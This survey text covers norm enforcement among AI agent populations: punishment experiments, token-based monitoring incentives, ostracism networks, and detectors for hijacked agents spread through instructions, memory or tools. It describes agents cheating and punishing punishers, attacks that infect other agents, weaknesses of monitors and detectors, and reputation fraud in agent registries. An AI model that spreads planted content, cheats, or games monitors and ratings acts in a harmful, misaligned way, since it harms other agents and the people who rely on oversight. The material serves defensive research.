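Some language models pay to punish others even without a metanorm or an evolved willingness to punish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to a common fund in each of 15 rounds. Agents could join a group with sanctions, where a member could spend one token to remove three tokens from another member or give it one. Every language model gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people in a similar earlier experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave.

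Agents running Llama-3.3-70B still contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people did. But none of them contributed 5 tokens or fewer, so the experiment hardly tested whether they would punish a free rider. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time and chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time.

In later experiments, many models punished readily but to little benefit. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested small open-weight models in a similar game with groups of four. The option to punish raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions for four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, in one case by about half of what agents had available. Contributions tended to fall most for the models that spent most on punishment, and did not change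 for the two that never punished.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* also found slightly lower contributions with punishment at all six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. At three of those sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The largest model punished low contributors more. These patterns changed with the wording of the prompt, so they are weak evidence about any particular model.

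Metanorms can go wrong in the same way. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024), GPT-4 agents played a version of Axelrod's game. The overview *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reports that in two of ten runs with agents told to be very bold and vengeful, almost all the agents cheated and then punished those who had punished cheating. It also describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources.

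The cost of punishing may not be the main influence on these decisions. *Outraged AI* (2025) let language models, acting as uninvolved observers, pay to punish an unfair division between two others, and concluded that the models prioritise emotion over cost. Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may behave differently. Still, the older models' main problem seems to be poor targeting of punishment rather than unwillingness to pay for it. This favours a scheme that rewards agents for finding real violations over one that only lets them punish.

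### A fee for posting and a reward for finding violations

Alechina and colleagues designed such a scheme for their forum. It uses tokens that have no value except to pay for posts. An agent gains 1 when its post appears, and checking somebody else's post costs the checker a smaller amount, α. In the first version, agents break the rules only by accident, and a known share *b* of posts is forbidden. When an agent wants to post, the following happens:

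1. The agent gives one token to another agent, chosen at random from those with fewer than *k* + 1/*b* tokens.
2. It asks for volunteers to check the post. Every agent with fewer than *k* tokens volunteers, and a random draw selects one.
3. If the volunteer finds nothing wrong, the post appears and the volunteer earns nothing.
4. If the volunteer shows that the post is forbidden, the forum discards it. A randomly chosen agent with at least 1/*b* tokens then gives the volunteer 1/*b* tokens.

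If a fifth of posts are forbidden (*b* = 0.2), the reward for finding one is 5 tokens. A check then has a one-in-five chance of earning the reward, so it earns one token on average, which is the price of a post. Agents running out of tokens therefore have a reason to check, and those with *k* or more can stop checking for a while.

The random payments in steps 1 and 4 keep the total number of tokens constant, although a compliant agent may have to pay 5 tokens for somebody else's violation. Suppose the forum collected the fees and paid the rewards itself. Over 100 posts it would collect 100 tokens and expect to pay out 100, at 5 tokens for each of 20 forbidden posts. If there were 12 forbidden posts, it would pay out 60 and 40 tokens would leave circulation. If there were 28, it would pay out 140 and add 40 tokens. These differences would accumulate. Agents often cannot afford to post when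 there are too few tokens, and when there are too many, almost every agent has at least *k* and nobody volunteers to check.

Alechina and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents and they value future payoffs highly enough, there is a value of *k* at which no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by breaking the scheme's rules while the others follow them. A volunteer then checks each post, so no forbidden post appears. But a forum where nobody checks is also stable, because no agent gains by being the only one to check. The forum therefore has to announce the value of *k* and persuade enough agents to use it.

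Checking everything is worthwhile only if violations do enough harm. If each forbidden post that appears does the forum harm *C*, an unchecked post is worth 1 − *bC* on average to the forum and its agents together. Checking changes this average to 1 − *b* − α, because the forum discards forbidden posts and somebody has to check every post. If *b* = 0.2 and α = 0.1, checking is worthwhile once *C* exceeds 1.5. If only 1% of posts are forbidden and α is still 0.1, *C* has to exceed 11.

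Newcomers start with no tokens, because otherwise an owner could spend an agent's starting tokens without checking anything and then register it again under a new name, a simple form of Sybil attack. To get tokens, a newcomer has to check posts or wait to receive another agent's fee at random. At *b* = 0.2, it needs five checks on average to find its first forbidden post, and about 11% of newcomers would find none in ten checks. This burden is milder than the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, because newcomers do useful work and eventually receive tokens for it. Alechina and colleagues suggest that starting tokens might be less risky where agents value having their name on their posts, since they would then lose something by leaving.

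They also simulated the scheme with 1,000 agents, an average of two tokens each, *k* = 5 and *b* = 0.2. Over a million rounds, the distribution of tokens stayed very close to the one their theory predicted. When they started from an extreme distribution, in which every agent had either no tokens or nine, the simulation took about five rounds per agent to get close to the predicted distribution. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was ten times as big, though perhaps still tolerable.

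In another version, five agents paid one token each for every reward, so no single agent suddenly lost 5. The distribution of tokens remained stable, but more agents had none. These simulations show that the supply of tokens is stable when agents use the threshold *k*, but they do not test whether real agents would choose to use it. An agent that never checks anything still receives other agents' fees at random, so it can still post, though less often.

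### Why deliberate violations cannot all be caught

In the second version, agents choose whether to break the rules, and a forbidden post that appears is worth more than 1 to its author. Monitors still earn tokens only when they find something. Alechina and colleagues prove that no stable arrangement can then catch every violation. Suppose there were one:

1. An agent that submitted a forbidden post would always lose it and get 0, while a permitted post would earn 1. No agent would submit a forbidden post.
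2. Monitors would then have nothing to find and would never earn a reward. A volunteer could save the effort of checking and simply report that the post was fine.
3. If nobody really checked, an agent could submit a forbidden post and get away with it. The arrangement would therefore not be stable.

The remedy is to leave some posts unchecked and accept a small share of violations. Suppose a permitted post is worth 1 and a forbidden post is worth 2. The forum waits until an agent has submitted its post, then has it checked with probability one half. A forbidden post has a 50% chance of earning 2, so it is worth 1 on average, the same as a permitted post. In general, if a forbidden post is worth κ, the forum checks a share 1 − 1/κ of posts.

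The designer also chooses a tolerable violation rate, say 1% of submitted posts. A finder receives 100 tokens, so a check again earns one token on average. To keep the rate near 1%, the forum tracks the share of forbidden posts among those checked. If that share differs clearly from 1%, the forum changes how often it checks. When the observed share is β, it checks a share 1 − 0.01/(2β) of posts:

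| Submitted posts that are forbidden | Posts checked | Average value of a forbidden post | Submitted posts that are forbidden and appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 37.5% | 1.25 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 0.2 | 0.5% |

Above 1%, violating is worth less than complying, so agents have a reason to violate less. Below 1%, the forum checks so few posts that violating becomes profitable. Alechina and colleagues call this perverse, but monitors need some violations to detect.

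The scheme removes the advantage of violating the norm but doesn't give compliant agents an advantage. At the 1% rate, forbidden and permitted posts both earn 1 on average. Compliant agents also share the work of checking and the harm from the forbidden posts that appear.

A reward of 100 tokens would also need a different economy from the one in the simulations. With 1,000 agents and 2,000 tokens, at most 20 agents could hold 100 tokens at once, and usually nobody could pay. The forum would need many more tokens in circulation, or would have to collect one token from each of 100 agents. Monitors' earnings would also vary widely, with 37% of monitors still having found nothing after 100 checks.

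### Where the token scheme is fragile

The scheme assumes that a monitor that finds a violation can prove it with almost no effort. This is plausible for a copied image, where the monitor can point to the original, but not for an abusive comment. Without proof, a monitor could earn 100 tokens by falsely reporting a permitted post.

Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, deal with norms that are a matter of judgement. To catch posts that most of the community would consider unacceptable, they combine tokens with peer prediction, a family of methods that pay people for a report according to how it relates to other people's reports. Because the majority's opinion is the standard, this approach offers little protection to an agent whose posts are acceptable but unpopular.

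The scheme also assumes that a check never misses a violation. Alechina and colleagues say they can easily adapt it to less reliable checks, but the forum would have to check more posts. Suppose monitors caught only 52.6% of forbidden posts, the detection rate of the first language-model judge in *SafetyDrift*. If a forbidden post is worth 2, the forum would have to check 95% of posts instead of half (0.5 ÷ 0.526). If it is worth 2.2, violating would remain profitable even if the forum checked every post.

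The 1% violation rate assumes that agents choose forbidden posts exactly 1% of the time, though they have no reason to, since permitted and forbidden posts earn them the same on average. Agents may also gain different amounts from forbidden posts. An agent that gets 3 from a forbidden post would average 1.5 when the forum checks half of posts, so it would violate every time. The forum partly corrects for this by checking more posts as violations increase. With enough such agents, the violation rate would settle at about 1.5%, where the forum checks two-thirds of posts and a forbidden post earns these agents 1 on average.

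The adjustment even limits the harm from hijacked agents that ignore payoffs. As long as enough volunteers are available, the share of forbidden posts that appear stays at 0.5% however many agents submit (last column of the table). But compliant agents have to do much of the extra checking.

If every agent on the forum obeyed the norms regardless of the payoffs, monitors would never earn a reward and would have no reason to keep looking, so they would be unlikely to catch the first violator. The forum could avoid this by submitting forbidden test posts itself and discarding any that nobody catches. If monitors could not tell test posts from real ones, they would have a reason to keep looking even when no agent broke a norm. The impossibility proof would not apply, because it assumes that only the agents submit posts.

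A group of agents could try to exploit the rewards by having one member submit a forbidden post in the hope that another will check it and collect 100 tokens. Alechina and colleagues argue that the group would gain nothing on average, because the random draws make its members as likely to pay a reward as to receive one. This seems too optimistic, because an agent with fewer than 100 tokens can never pay a reward, so a group of such agents could collect rewards without that risk.

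To avoid relying on a central bank, Alechina and colleagues have every agent keep a record of how many tokens each of the others holds. The agents compare records, and if any two disagree, the whole system stops. No group can then profit by lying about its tokens, but a single malicious agent can shut down the forum by reporting a false balance.

Alechina and colleagues propose to fix this with Byzantine agreement, a family of procedures that let honest participants agree on a record even when others lie. The basic procedures work if fewer than a third of the agents are malicious, and versions that use digital signatures work with any number. They believe the rest of the scheme would also work reasonably well against malicious agents, but they have no formal proof. A forum could avoid the problem by keeping the accounts itself, but its agents would then have to trust it with their balances.

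## Cutting violators off from the network

The token scheme rewards agents for looking for violations. Agents can also protect one another without a reward by refusing to deal with violators they know about. This practice, called ostracism, needs no central enforcer, and if enough agents take part, the violator has nobody left to exploit.

In *A multiagent network for peer norm enforcement*, Perreau de Pinninck, Sierra and Schorlemmer (2009) designed a network where agents gradually ostracise violators, each acting on what it has learned for itself.

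### How agents refuse passage

Each agent in this network has direct links to a few neighbours and can reach other agents only through them. Suppose agent A wants to share a file:

1. A asks its neighbour B for possible partners, and B offers some or all of its own neighbours.
2. A picks one of these, C, and asks it for further partners. C offers D, and A chooses to share the file with D.
3. The file travels through B and C in encrypted form, so they cannot read it.
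4. If the file breaks a norm, for instance because it is too large, D can send the decrypted contents to B and C.

B and C can check D's report by encrypting the contents again with D's public key and comparing the result with the message they passed on. This makes it hard for D to invent a violation. Agents outside the path have nothing to compare the report with, so D reports only to B and C.

Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues define four responses to a known violator:

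- An avoiding agent refuses to interact with it.
- A blocking agent offers it no partners.
- A protecting agent never offers it as a partner to others.
- An informing agent that suffers a violation reports it to the agents on the path.

An agent that does all four is "full blocking".

### The most that violators can get away with

One example is an information-sharing forum with 100 agents, 10 of them violators, and 500 links, so each agent has ten neighbours on average. If all agents merely avoid the violators they know, each violator can still exploit each of the other 99 agents once, for a maximum of 990 violations. If all agents use full blocking, the maximum falls to 100.

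A violator can reach its victims only through its own neighbours. When it breaks a norm, the victim informs every agent on the path between them, including the violator's neighbour. That neighbour then stops offering partners to the violator and stops sending other agents to it. The violator can therefore use each of its ten links for only one violation.

Agents have to combine these responses. If agents block and protect but do not inform, the neighbour never learns about violations against distant agents. If they inform but do not block, the neighbour knows about the violation but keeps helping the violator find victims. In both cases the maximum stays at 990.

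Some of these violations could be against other violators. If we count only violations against compliant agents, and assume that violators take no part in enforcement, the maximum is 900 with avoidance and about 90 with full blocking. With full blocking, the 90 compliant agents therefore suffer at most about one violation each on average, instead of ten.

The calculation assumes that the network never changes. Each new link gives a violator another chance, so one that can keep adding links or registering new identities escapes the limit. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest marking new links as high risk. An agent at the end of such a link could interact with its neighbour but would get no further partners until it had proved trustworthy.

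The calculation also assumes that agents never mistake a permitted action for a violation. Suppose they misjudge 2% of a compliant agent's interactions and never restore a link they have cut. Each mistake removes at least one of the agent's ten links, so on average it loses all contact within 500 interactions. Agents could restore links after a while, but this would also give violators another chance to break the norms.

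### When only some agents enforce

On an open network, some compliant agents will not enforce norms. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues ran 552,960 simulations of networks containing violators, enforcers and compliant agents that interacted with any agent. The enforcers always avoided known violators, and some also used the other responses. The violation rate is the share of a violator's possible interactions in which it broke the norm.

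| Change | Effect on the violation rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Enforcers make up 50% of agents instead of 10% | −17.8 |
| Enforcers also protect | −7.4 |
| Enforcers also block | −3.1 |
| Enforcers also inform | −0.3 |
| The network is a tree instead of random | +13.4 |

Informing had little effect because it helped at first and backfired later. It lowered the violation rate by 1.15 points in runs with fewer rounds than agents, but raised it by 0.40 points in runs with more rounds than agents. Enforcers who report a violator warn other enforcers, but they also reveal themselves as enforcers to the violators among the recipients. In a long run, violators identify most of the enforcers and pick other victims.

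Informing can protect the agents that report violations but shift the harm to compliant agents that don't report them. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues suggest that enforcers send reports only to selected agents, or only early on.

Trees did worst for a related reason. In a tree, as in an organisation chart, only one path connects any two agents, so those near the top sit on many paths and receive many reports. Trees had the fewest violations in the researchers' earlier simulations, where only enforcers used these reports, but the most once violators also used them to learn whom to avoid.

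In a tree-shaped network, an agent that refuses to pass requests to a neighbour that broke a norm may also cut off the compliant agents beyond it, which can be a large part of the network. A violator in such a position can threaten to split the network if others punish it. Extra links remove this threat but give violators more opportunities to break norms. Perreau de Pinninck and colleagues recommend a random network unless the designer controls every agent that passes requests on, in which case a tree works well.

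### What exclusion costs those who remain

Even if exclusion leaves the rest of the network connected, the remaining agents lose whatever the violator might have contributed later. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) studies groups where each member gains more when more members cooperate. A member that has just cheated can promise to cooperate from now on and point out that expelling it would hurt everyone. If the group accepts this argument, the threat of expulsion won't deter cheating.

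In their model, each round begins with a vote in which a single member can expel another for one round. The remaining members then choose whether to cooperate. A member loses more by being expelled than it could gain by cheating. Members vote against anyone who cheated in the previous round, and against anyone who should have voted to expel a cheat but did not. Each member would benefit a little from keeping the cheat, but any member that did not vote to expel it would be expelled next.

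Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, since no punishment can follow, so a smaller group does no worse in that round. Members therefore lose nothing by expelling anyone who cheats in the second-to-last round, which makes the threat of expulsion credible and gives everyone a reason to cooperate in that round. Working backwards, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen prove that cooperation in every round except the last is stable if members care enough about future payoffs. However, a group where everyone always cheats is also stable.

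Voting to ostracize violators avoids the problems that undermined Axelrod's metanorm, because agents give up nothing by voting and everyone sees who failed to vote. Full blocking does burden agents slightly, because they have to remember violators and give up partners. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also show that ostracism can enforce rules that leave the group worse off. By the same logic, sellers that had agreed to keep prices high could expel one that undercut them.

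### Hijacked agents that pass harm on

Ostracism suits violators that choose to break the rules. But an attacker can also hijack a compliant agent by planting false or malicious content in its instructions, its memory or the output of a tool. The agent then repeats that content to others, which may accept it and pass it on.

In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that an attacker controls directly from "infected" agents, which were harmless until other agents persuaded them. They let attackers spread harmful content for one round, then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers with one that also dealt with infected agents. Two rounds later, harm was 11% higher under the attackers-only defence when the attack used agents' memories and 30% higher when it used their tools. Stopping the original violator is therefore not enough once compliant agents have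 begun to repeat its message.

In most experiments on this problem, each agent in a team answers a question, reads its neighbours' answers and responds again over three rounds, while a few agents try to mislead the rest. Researchers count the agents that give wrong or harmful answers. This count includes honest mistakes, so it is above zero even before the agents exchange messages. Each team has a single operator that can read every message, which makes the team easier to monitor than agents with different owners.

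### Finding hijacked agents from their messages

A filter that reads one message at a time may miss harm that is visible only in how a claim moves between agents. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, instead use a graph of who said what to whom. After each round, their program does the following:

1. It converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It builds a graph in which each agent is a point and each message is a link from its sender to its recipient.
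3. A neural network combines each agent's own messages with those of its neighbours and estimates the probability that the agent is compromised. Researchers train this network on conversations where they know which agents were under attack.
4. The program cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags. They can still receive messages, but nobody receives theirs.

The table shows the share of agents that gave wrong answers when the attackers received misleading instructions and all agents ran on DeepSeek-V3. In a chain, each agent passes messages to the next, and in a star, one central agent connects all the others.

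| Network shape | Initial answers | After three rounds | After three rounds with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 23.8% | 55.2% | 31.3% |
| Tree | 24.7% | 63.4% | 28.8% |
| Star | 24.7% | 74.4% | 29.1% |
| Random | 23.8% | 76.3% | 32.2% |

The harm spread furthest in the star and random networks, where cutting links also helped most. This pattern was less clear with other models. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the random network ended with the fewest wrong answers of the four networks.

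G-Safeguard also worked in larger groups. After training on teams of eight, it cut the final share of wrong answers in groups of 20 to 80 agents to at most 12%, compared with 23% to 51% without it. But when attackers used tools against teams running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, harm was 3 to 8 points higher with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network shapes, possibly because it silenced agents whose correct answers would have helped the others.

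### Unfamiliar attacks and false isolations

G-Safeguard must be trained on labelled attacks, and a new attack may look different. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on normal conversations only. They created artificial violators by adding random noise to the numbers representing some agents' messages, then trained the detector to separate these agents from the rest. In use, the detector ranks agents by how much they differ from the others in their group.

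Miao and colleagues compared the two detectors by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. G-Safeguard scored 0.94 to 1.00 when trained on the same kind of attack, and BlindGuard scored 0.60 to 0.94. When G-Safeguard had trained on misleading instructions but the attack used agents' memories, it scored 0.60 to 0.64 and BlindGuard scored 0.73 to 0.79. An open network will probably meet unfamiliar attacks often, so the lower scores are more realistic.

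BlindGuard can score highly and still isolate compliant agents. In these tests, exactly three agents were compromised and BlindGuard always isolated the three most suspicious, so for every compromised agent it missed, it isolated a compliant one. In a team of eight, catching two of the three would give a true positive rate of 67% and a false positive rate of 20%. If an operator kept this rule when no attack was under way, BlindGuard would isolate three compliant agents every time.

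Ranking agents by how unusual they are can also put agents that resist an attack at risk. If most of a group has accepted a false claim, an agent that still gives the correct answer may look the most suspicious.

Graph-based detectors are usually designed for agents that speak in fixed rounds, but agents on a forum can post at any time. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of compromised agents caught with the share of flags that are correct. Graph-based detection scored 0.72 when agents acted in rounds and 0.38 when they did not. If a quarter of agents were compromised, flagging every agent would score 0.40.

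Xu and colleagues' own detector scored 0.93 without fixed rounds. It compares a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while writing a reply, with their average during normal work, and does not read the messages. This suits an operator that runs the models itself, but a forum whose members use their own software has no access to the activations.

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or early 2025. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detection methods on teams that included more recent models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The agents solved linked puzzles with a known correct result for each step, and all the errors were their own, with no attackers involved. The methods relied heavily on labelled examples, and errors that set off further errors were among the hardest to detect. If the same holds for attacks, a network may isolate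 an agent that only repeated a harmful message and leave the message's original source connected.

Checking only the final result would miss some failed steps, because 8% to 30% of them, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the team still solved.

### Cutting links or repairing the agent

Isolating a hijacked agent protects the others, but they lose its work. In Xu and colleagues' tests, teams completed 83% of tasks when the defence isolated suspected agents and 97% when it repaired them by shifting their activations back towards normal.

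INFA-Guard replaces attackers with copies of the agent it rates least suspicious, but keeps infected agents in the team and uses a language model to remove harmful content from their replies. It also uses the graph to avoid isolating agents by mistake. An infected agent must have got the harmful content from a neighbour, so if all the neighbours of an agent labelled infected look harmless, the program rechecks the label.

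*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and traces the harm to its source. The program records each agent's messages, memory and tool results in every round. Starting from the most suspicious entries, it follows the links between entries and uses a language model to judge which are harmful. A harmful entry with no harmful entry before it is a source. The program repairs the source, for example by deleting a false memory, and then has the affected agents redo their later steps.

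They also tested a version that cut links instead of repairing the source. The table gives the share of tasks in which the team as a whole succeeded or resisted the attack.

| Attack through | No defence | Cutting links | Repairing the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading instructions | 55.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Tools | 51.7% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Memory | 53.3% | 85.0% | 93.3% |

Cutting links produced most of the improvement, and repair added another 7 to 10 points. The finding that both measures help is more reliable than any ranking of the programs. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with misleading instructions in random networks, 23.3% of agents gave wrong answers under INFA-Guard and 31.7% under G-Safeguard. *PropGuard* reports a similar test in which INFA-Guard had no advantage, with 28.7% of agents wrong under INFA-Guard and 27.3% under G-Safeguard.

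Repair also requires more control than an open network has. A platform can stop delivering an agent's messages, but if the agent runs on somebody else's computer, only its owner can clean its memory or make it redo its work. The platform's best option is probably to cut the agent's outgoing links, tell the owner why, and restore the links once the owner has fixed the problem.

G-Safeguard cuts only a flagged agent's outgoing links, so the agent can still receive correct information, whereas BlindGuard cuts links in both directions. A temporary cut does less damage than a permanent one when the detector is wrong. If cuts were permanent, attackers could remove competitors from the network by hijacking them.

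## Sharing reputations to protect agents that comply

In the ostracism network, a victim reports a violation only to the agents on the path between it and the violator. Agents can also pass on what they know to everyone they meet, so that even strangers know whom to distrust. An early series of simulations tested whether sharing reputations this way stops compliant agents from losing out to violators. Conte and Castelfranchi built the first version in 1995, and Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) added reputations. Hales (2002) set out the rules in detail, rebuilt the model and extended it in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*.

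### Fifty agents and 25 pieces of food

Fifty simple software agents move around a 10-by-10 grid that always contains 25 food items. Each agent starts with 40 units of energy and dies if it runs out. A move uses 1 unit and a food item provides 20. Eating takes several turns, during which a neighbour may attack. Each agent loses 4 units in an attack, and the attacker takes the food if it is stronger. Each new food item belongs to whichever agent is nearest when it appears.

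Violators attack any eating neighbour that is not stronger than they are. Compliant agents follow the same rule, except that they never attack an agent eating its own food. If all 50 agents comply, they end with a total of 5,585 units on average, compared with 4,727 if all violate the norm. The norm therefore benefits the population as a whole, but when only half the agents comply, the violators do much better.

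| What compliant agents know | Violators' total | Compliant agents' total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about past attacks | 5,897 | 2,634 | 3,263 |
| Which agents have attacked them | 5,973 | 3,764 | 2,209 |
| Which agents have attacked them or others | 4,968 | 4,734 | 234 |

(The figures for each half seem to use the scale of a full population of 50.)

In the second row, a compliant agent that loses energy to an attack while eating its own food marks the attacker as a violator. From then on, it attacks the violator whenever the violator is eating and is no stronger than it is. In the third row, compliant agents also copy the marks made by any neighbour they have not themselves marked as a violator.

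Sharing reputations narrows the gap because agents can learn from each other's losses as well as their own. With 25 violators and 25 compliant agents, it could take 625 attacks (25 × 25) before every compliant agent had encountered every violator. If the compliant agents share what they know, 25 attacks can be enough. Each violator must still cheat one agent before the others can be warned, because the agents have no other way to recognise it.

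Compliant agents in this model protect themselves by retaliating, whereas the ostracism network relied on refusing contact. When compliant agents began to share their marks, the number of attacks they made rose from 1,284 to 2,031 per run. They gained 970 units of energy and the violators lost 1,005, so sharing mostly moved energy from violators to compliant agents.

In Hales's version, the agents act one at a time in random order. The violators' advantage was 2,584 units without memory, 2,459 with private memory and 437 with sharing. Private memory made little difference, but sharing again removed most of the advantage. The benefit of sharing is more robust than that of private memory, although compliant agents still finished behind violators in both versions.

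### Judging whole groups

Hales then let agents judge whole groups, so that one victim could expose many violators at once. Every agent belongs to a group, and all the others can see which one. Compliant agents keep a single mark for each group, and one attack by any member permanently marks the whole group. The next table shows the results when compliant agents share their marks.

| How agents judge one another | Violators' total | Compliant agents' total |
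|---|---|---|
| Individually | 4,317 | 3,880 |
| By ten groups, mixed at random | 4,286 | 3,820 |
| By ten uniform groups | 3,906 | 4,370 |
| By two uniform groups | 3,730 | 4,559 |
| By two groups, after swapping one agent from each | 4,146 | 3,993 |

Compliant agents did better than violators when each group contained only one kind of agent. With two such groups, the first attack revealed all 25 violators, 24 of whom had not yet harmed anyone.

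The swap put one violator among 24 compliant agents and one compliant agent among 24 violators, so each group's reputation was still accurate for 96% of its members. That was enough to put the violators ahead again. Once the misplaced violator attacked, compliant agents marked their own group and stopped respecting one another's food. They made 2,561 attacks per run, nearly as many as the violators' 2,666.

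The totals partly hide this breakdown, and a small gap in payoffs does not by itself show that a norm is working. After the swap, compliant agents still had slightly more energy than when agents judged one another individually (3,993 against 3,880), but only because they had largely stopped complying.

### Judging agents by vendor or model

A forum could apply the same idea to the company or model behind each agent. This makes sense when a faulty release causes the violations. But agents running on one model can behave very differently, so most vendors' customers form a mixed group. Large groups are also very likely to include a violator. If 1% of agents violate a norm, a random group of 25 has a 22% chance of including at least one violator, but a group of 1,000 almost certainly includes one. Under Hales's rule, nearly every large vendor would soon have a bad reputation.

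A more sensible rule would start with the group's record and give more weight to an agent's own record as it grows. Many language models already do something like this. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, put agents in two arbitrarily named groups and had them divide points among themselves for ten rounds. Each agent then split ten points between two others and could keep some for itself. After learning that a member of their own group had cheated, agents on 14 of 15 OpenAI models gave that member nothing. On 14 of the 15, they changed what they gave the group's other members by less than one point.

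When a member's own record conflicted with its group's behaviour, the 11 stronger models relied on the member's record and the four smallest relied on the group's. However, behaviour that a group repeated over many rounds affected how agents treated strangers with the same label. An honest newcomer could therefore be treated badly because of how other agents from its vendor had behaved. Chen's labels were arbitrary, so the experiment does not show how models treat real company names.

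### Who reports, and to how many others

Hales's agents lose nothing by sharing information, but rating a partner takes time. Santos, Pacheco and Santos, in *Indirect Reciprocity and Costly Assessment in Multiagent Systems*, studied pairs in which one agent can give up 1 unit of payoff so that the other gains 5, and the other can give up some payoff to report what happened. Self-interested agents have little reason to report, and without reports the reputations that sustain cooperation disappear.

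Cooperation survived when agents could predict whether their partner would report them. A platform could help agents predict this by publishing the reports each agent has made. Agents would then have a reason to report, since others would treat known reporters better. But compliant agents that never report would become easier targets, much as violators in the ostracism network learned to avoid enforcers and pick other victims.

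Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, examined how widely information should spread. Ten learning agents collected apples from patches that stop regrowing once empty, and could temporarily remove one another from the game. Agents with reputations collected more than 110 apples each on average, compared with about 50 without. Sharing opinions with the whole population produced the highest returns but distributed them less equally. Wu and Silva suggest that when opinions spread this widely, everyone repeatedly removes an agent with a bad reputation, which leaves it little chance to recover. Sharing only with nearby agents kept most of the benefit and avoided the drop in equality.

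Sharing reputations only locally would help a compliant agent with an undeserved bad reputation, since fewer others would act on the mistake. But Wu and Silva's training also rewarded each agent directly for having a good reputation, and a platform cannot build that incentive into other owners' agents.

### Ratings in an open registry

The ERC-8004 registries offer a large real-world test of shared reputations. Anyone can register an agent there and publicly rate other owners' agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May.

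| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left without them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

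Most of the registered identities are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% do not even link to a description of the agent.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts could be traced to the same original source of money. This may catch some independent people who got their first funds from a common service, but many flagged accounts also reused the same scores and labels across long lists of agents. For agents that also had other ratings, the flagged reviewers' ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum and lowered them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Much of this activity may be automated filler rather than targeted fraud, but filler is no more useful than fraud to an agent deciding whom to trust.

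The registry checks only that owners and operators do not rate their own agents, and an owner can get around this with a second account. On each of the three chains, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. For half of the agents with ratings on a 100-point scale, a single perfect rating was enough to lift the average above 90. Submitting a rating typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

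Ruining a good reputation is just as easy. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its summary function takes a plain average. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. The standard warns against unfiltered averages and leaves other services to filter the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that the systems meant to judge reviewers' reliability did not yet exist.

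The registries have grown a lot since May. ASPERN's *rating changes*, a page from a commercial tracker, showed a live count of about 2.36 million registrations around the beginning of December 2026. Ten addresses had written 34% of all ratings, and 92% of rated agents had only one reviewer.

Reputation scores can also be uninformative even when nobody manipulates them. In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged the quality of about 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents on the forum Moltbook. The quality of an agent's comments had almost no correlation (0.02) with its karma, the forum's reputation score. Karma seems to measure popularity, so it gives agents little reason to comply with norms.

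### Repairing the registry

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes, which they have not tested:

- a standard check of whether a registered agent is active
- fixed units and ranges for each type of rating
- a median or trimmed average, with a limit on each reviewer's influence
- a link from each rating to a payment or completed task
- a cost for rating that rises with the rating's influence
- a filter that treats reviewers with a common source of funds as one party

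Some of these changes would fail on their own. A median resists false ratings only while they are in the minority, and flagged reviewers wrote more than 90% of the ratings on two of the three chains. An owner could produce proof of payment by paying its own agent from another account. Violators could avoid the filter by funding their accounts separately. Together, the changes would make manipulation more expensive, which may be enough where little money is at stake. On Base, the median agent in the study's payment data had received $0.70.

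*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead limits how much victims can lose to a false reputation. Each agent has a limit on how far it trusts certain others, and a payment goes through only if chains of trust from the payer to the recipient have enough unused capacity. Suppose honest agents extend a total of 20 units of trust to a violator's accounts. The violator can create thousands of fake identities that vouch for one another, but every payment to them from an honest agent must still draw on those 20 units, so honest agents never have more than 20 units at risk. The capacity a payment uses becomes available again only if the transaction is satisfactory.

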